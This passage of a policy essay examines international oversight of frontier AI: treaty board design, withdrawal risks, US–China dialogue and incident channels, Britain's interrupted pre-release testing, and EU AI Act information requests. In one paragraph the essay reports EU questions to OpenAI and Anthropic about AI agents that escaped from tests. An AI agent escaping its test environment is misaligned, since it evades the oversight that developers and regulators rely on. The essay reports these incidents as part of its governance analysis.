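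The design of the governing board could address some of these objections. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten countries that the previous board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, and the list can change. An AI body could do the same, giving countries more influence as their AI industries grew. By contrast, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its general assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Trager and colleagues point out that powerful states may refuse to join unless they have extra influence, through weighted votes, permanent seats or a requirement of consensus.

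The board has to give the United States and China enough power to make joining acceptable, and everyone else enough to make the rules legitimate. One way to ease this conflict is to give members different powers over different questions. The frontier states could have more say over how inspectors protect secrets, since they have the most to lose from a leak, while the whole membership decides how to share benefits and when to exclude a country from trade. This would prevent the countries that sell the chips from deciding alone who may buy them, though it would not satisfy a government that objects to the limit itself.

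### Could established powers lock themselves in?

Lock-in appealed most to new democracies that feared a return to dictatorship. Neither the United States nor China, both established powers, fits that description. China's Communist Party doesn't expect to hand power to an opponent, so it has no obvious successor to bind. An American president might well want to bind the next one, because policy on AI can change quickly. Belfield hoped to build on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which used a compute threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government, but Stauffacher notes that the government has since rescinded the order.

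But the United States is badly suited to lock-in by treaty, because joining a treaty is much harder than leaving one. Ratification ordinarily takes two-thirds of the Senate, while presidents have left treaties without asking it, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from a treaty with Russia on missile defences. The United States has not ratified the test ban. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", according to the Arms Control Association, but he did not follow through. Russia did ratify the ban but reversed that decision after 23 years, which suggests that ratification doesn't guarantee a lasting commitment either.

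A rival's likely response could help keep a state in a treaty, much as courts and voters help hold a new democracy to its commitments. If the United States left an AI treaty, China would presumably resume its largest runs, and an American president would have to take that into account. This deters a state from leaving only while it expects the race to be worse for it than the treaty. In the invented example, with an expected accident loss of 30, a leading state with a 0.6 chance of winning loses 10 by leaving. If new algorithms raised its chance to 0.9, it would gain 20 by leaving. Such a change could happen even if everyone complied, if the treaty limited training but allowed research.

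Practical obstacles may do more than legal ones to keep a country from resuming the AI race. If a country had rewired its data centres so that the chips could no longer train large models together, and its specialists had moved to other work, a new government could announce its withdrawal in a day but would need much longer to start competing again. Inspectors might notice the preparations, or satellite images might reveal them, and the rival would have time to respond. Both countries would have to make these changes at the same pace, since the one that finished first would be at a disadvantage if the other backed out.

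## What outside scrutiny of AI governments have accepted and refused

By December 2026, governments had agreed to discuss AI with one another, and a few had arranged to test companies' models before release. No government had publicly agreed to let an international body inspect a training run. The table ranks the main arrangements from least to most intrusive.

| Level | Arrangement | What outsiders get | Who can stop it |
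|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | UN scientific panel | A yearly summary of research | The UN General Assembly |
| Exchange of views | US–China dialogue | Whatever each government chooses to tell | Either government |
| Incident warnings | US–China channel | Notice of some serious incidents | Either government |
| Voluntary testing | Britain's AI Security Institute | Models before release | The developer or, in practice, the US government |
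| Binding evaluation | European Commission | Documents and, if it asks, access to models | The EU, by changing its law, or a developer, by leaving the EU market |
| On-site inspection | None | Nothing | Not applicable |

### Exchanging views

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. The panel released its first assessment in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Governments don't have to give the panel access to anything, so they can support it without giving up control or revealing secrets.

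Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, complains that no multilateral body has staff who can examine a developer's work. He suggests that the UN start with a small testing unit and invite developers to give it the early access they already give the American and British governments. The unit would need no treaty, but it would depend on the goodwill of the developers and, as Britain found in September, of their government.

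Accascina finds the history of the IAEA encouraging because the agency existed by 1957, even though the rivalry between Washington and Moscow had seemed to rule it out in 1953. But neither superpower had to open its weapons plants to the IAEA, whereas an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the two leading powers.

The United States and China have set up bilateral talks. American officials proposed a dialogue when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to be more open with each other.

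ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council used nearly the same words but called the technology AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". A disagreement over a name is harmless, but two governments could also describe a limit on training runs differently.

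The agreement includes no verification or enforcement. Each government decides what to tell the other and can stop whenever it likes.

### Warning a rival about incidents

Issuing an incident warning could expose a government more than exchanging views, because reporting that an AI system has escaped control means admitting a failure and may reveal what the system can do. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. This ambiguity limits what each government gives up, but it also means that neither can take the other's silence as a sign that nothing has gone wrong.

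War on the Rocks compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These examples suggest that a hotline can help enemies when both want to avoid an accident. But voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia said it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that a European transparency agreement called for.

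On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help a future inspectorate, because inspectors would need tests that both countries accepted. Comparing methods would not require either country to hand over a model.

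### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what they would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

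The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, telling the television network CNBC that both presidents wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that involve AI. The governments did not include this in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because inspectors would have to know how each country's armed forces make decisions in wartime. The two countries had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024.

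The meeting did not end the dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

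### How Britain lost early access and regained it

Officials learn much more from testing a model before its release than from an incident warning, because they can find out for themselves what the model can do. The US government does this through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

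In June 2026 an executive order went further and provided for the US government to see certain models before anyone else outside the company. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order covers models according to a classified threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that a government can also compel what companies now offer voluntarily. Ten days after the order, the US government made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models.

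Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests American models before release, but only if the developers agree. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

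Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The official also said the White House wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

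According to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the companies had to choose between disappointing the institute and annoying the White House. When it launched Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible.

The news was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety and calling for a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

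On 11 October, less than three weeks after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

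If the policy the official described covered every new model, then either American testers had already finished with Astra when the institute tested it, or the White House had made an exception. A rule that the Americans go first might delay the institute's tests by only a few weeks. But if developers released their models as soon as the Americans had finished, the institute would have no access before release.

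The stated reason for the request was a disclosure cost. A model that is good at hacking could help foreign testers find weaknesses in American networks before the US government had fixed them. This worry is plausible even about an ally. Britain once worried about showing France how few weapons it had. But British officials told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision over Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The reversal doesn't show which explanation is right, because the White House could have relented after fixing the weaknesses or after British lobbying.

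The US government broke no treaty by making the request and didn't have to give notice. In Australia, the national government agreed to UN prison visits, but the authorities in charge of some buildings refused them. In the US case, the developers had given British testers early access, and the US government intervened. An AI inspectorate that relied on agreements with companies would face the same risk, whereas a treaty would at least bind the government too.

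### What the European Commission can demand

In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was in a weaker position than Britain to examine AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model designed for cybersecurity work, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, which the British institute had already tested. RUSI reports that developers hesitate to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. Developers were probably more willing to cooperate with the British institute because it can't fine anyone.

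Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

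The Commission would normally begin by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. The request is legally binding and must state its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, for this evaluation. That is more access than any of the three AI proposals scored earlier would clearly allow, but neither article lets officials enter a data centre.

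The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and the content they had used for training. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports instead that more than 30 companies had answered questions about safety and security, and that the requests also went to Chinese firms. If Chinese developers received the safety questions, the Commission has sent binding safety questions to companies from both leading AI powers, which would matter more for inspection than a copyright request.

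On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had submitted the incident reports that the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If companies that face large fines leave gaps in their reports, there will probably be larger gaps in what Washington and Beijing report through their channel, since neither government has promised to report any particular kind of incident.

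The steps Virkkunen described were all requests for information. She said these always come first and investigations could follow. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself. It has a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The value of the facilities will depend partly on their security. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would keep its access to models from creating a danger of its own, its spokesman gave no details.

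The European Commission comes closer than any other body to supranational scrutiny of frontier AI. An EU member can't exempt a domestic developer from the AI Act on its own. It would have to persuade other members to change the law, or leave the Union. But most members have no frontier developer, so they gave up little when they accepted these rules. The rules mainly burden American and Chinese companies, whose governments never consented to them.

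Those companies answer because they want to sell in Europe. This is good evidence that the regulator of a large market can obtain information without the home government's agreement, but it is little guide to whether the United States or China would admit inspectors. The Commission also has little leverage over a model that its developer uses internally and never offers to Europeans, although Virkkunen argues that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle.

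### What four governments say they want

Trump's statements on AI regulation in November were mixed. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he later announced "joint guardrails". But he rejected rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and told reporters that whoever wins the AI race wins.

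Bessent was more consistent. He said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to remain at the frontier. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a limit on its own training runs, especially if, like Bessent, it attributes the danger mainly to its rival's models.

The US government accepts some scrutiny of AI. It tests models itself, and on 9 October its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents. It seems to object mainly to foreigners deciding what American companies may build or seeing their models first.

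China's official statements are warmer but commit it to about as little. In the published accounts of the September and November meetings, its government supports dialogue, coordination and human control, but the accounts don't mention inspection or any other form of verification. Key4biz's *Trump* contrasts Xi's calls for cooperation with China's complaints about American chip restrictions. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could legally get, which makes chips a weaker inducement for China to accept inspectors.

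Britain is the most enthusiastic of the four about international rules. Its government says no country can tackle the risks alone, and Burnham plans to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But most of the models Britain wants to examine belong to American companies, so it would learn about other countries' technology while revealing relatively little about its own.

Russia's official position is vague. After the first meeting of the leaders of Russia, China and the United States, held in Shenzhen on the same day, Putin said they broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats. The article quoting him, *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026) by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, gave no details of any agreement.

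Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian scholar at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that it is practically impossible to verify a comprehensive AI ban. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the large number of users and the many systems that can contain AI. His opinion isn't official policy. His argument is stronger against a general ban than against a limit on very large training runs, which are harder to hide.

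### How much a few months can show

Most of these events took place between May and November 2026, and a single American administration made many of the decisions. They can't show how another president would act, or whether the Commission will use its stronger powers against a developer that resists. The British case shows that a government can interrupt foreign testing with an informal request, but not how often this will happen. The dispute ended before anyone learned how long the companies would have complied.

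None of the four governments has had to vote on a treaty with inspections, so their current statements are not final refusals. Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections before the 1987 missile treaty, and American and Chinese leaders could do the same, perhaps after a serious accident or if one country came to doubt it could win the AI race.

The record also doesn't show which cost matters more. Trump's attacks on "globalist" rules suggest that he objects to losing control, while the request about British testing suggests that the officials who made it feared disclosure. Safeguards that kept model weights secret might satisfy those officials, but they wouldn't address Trump's objection.
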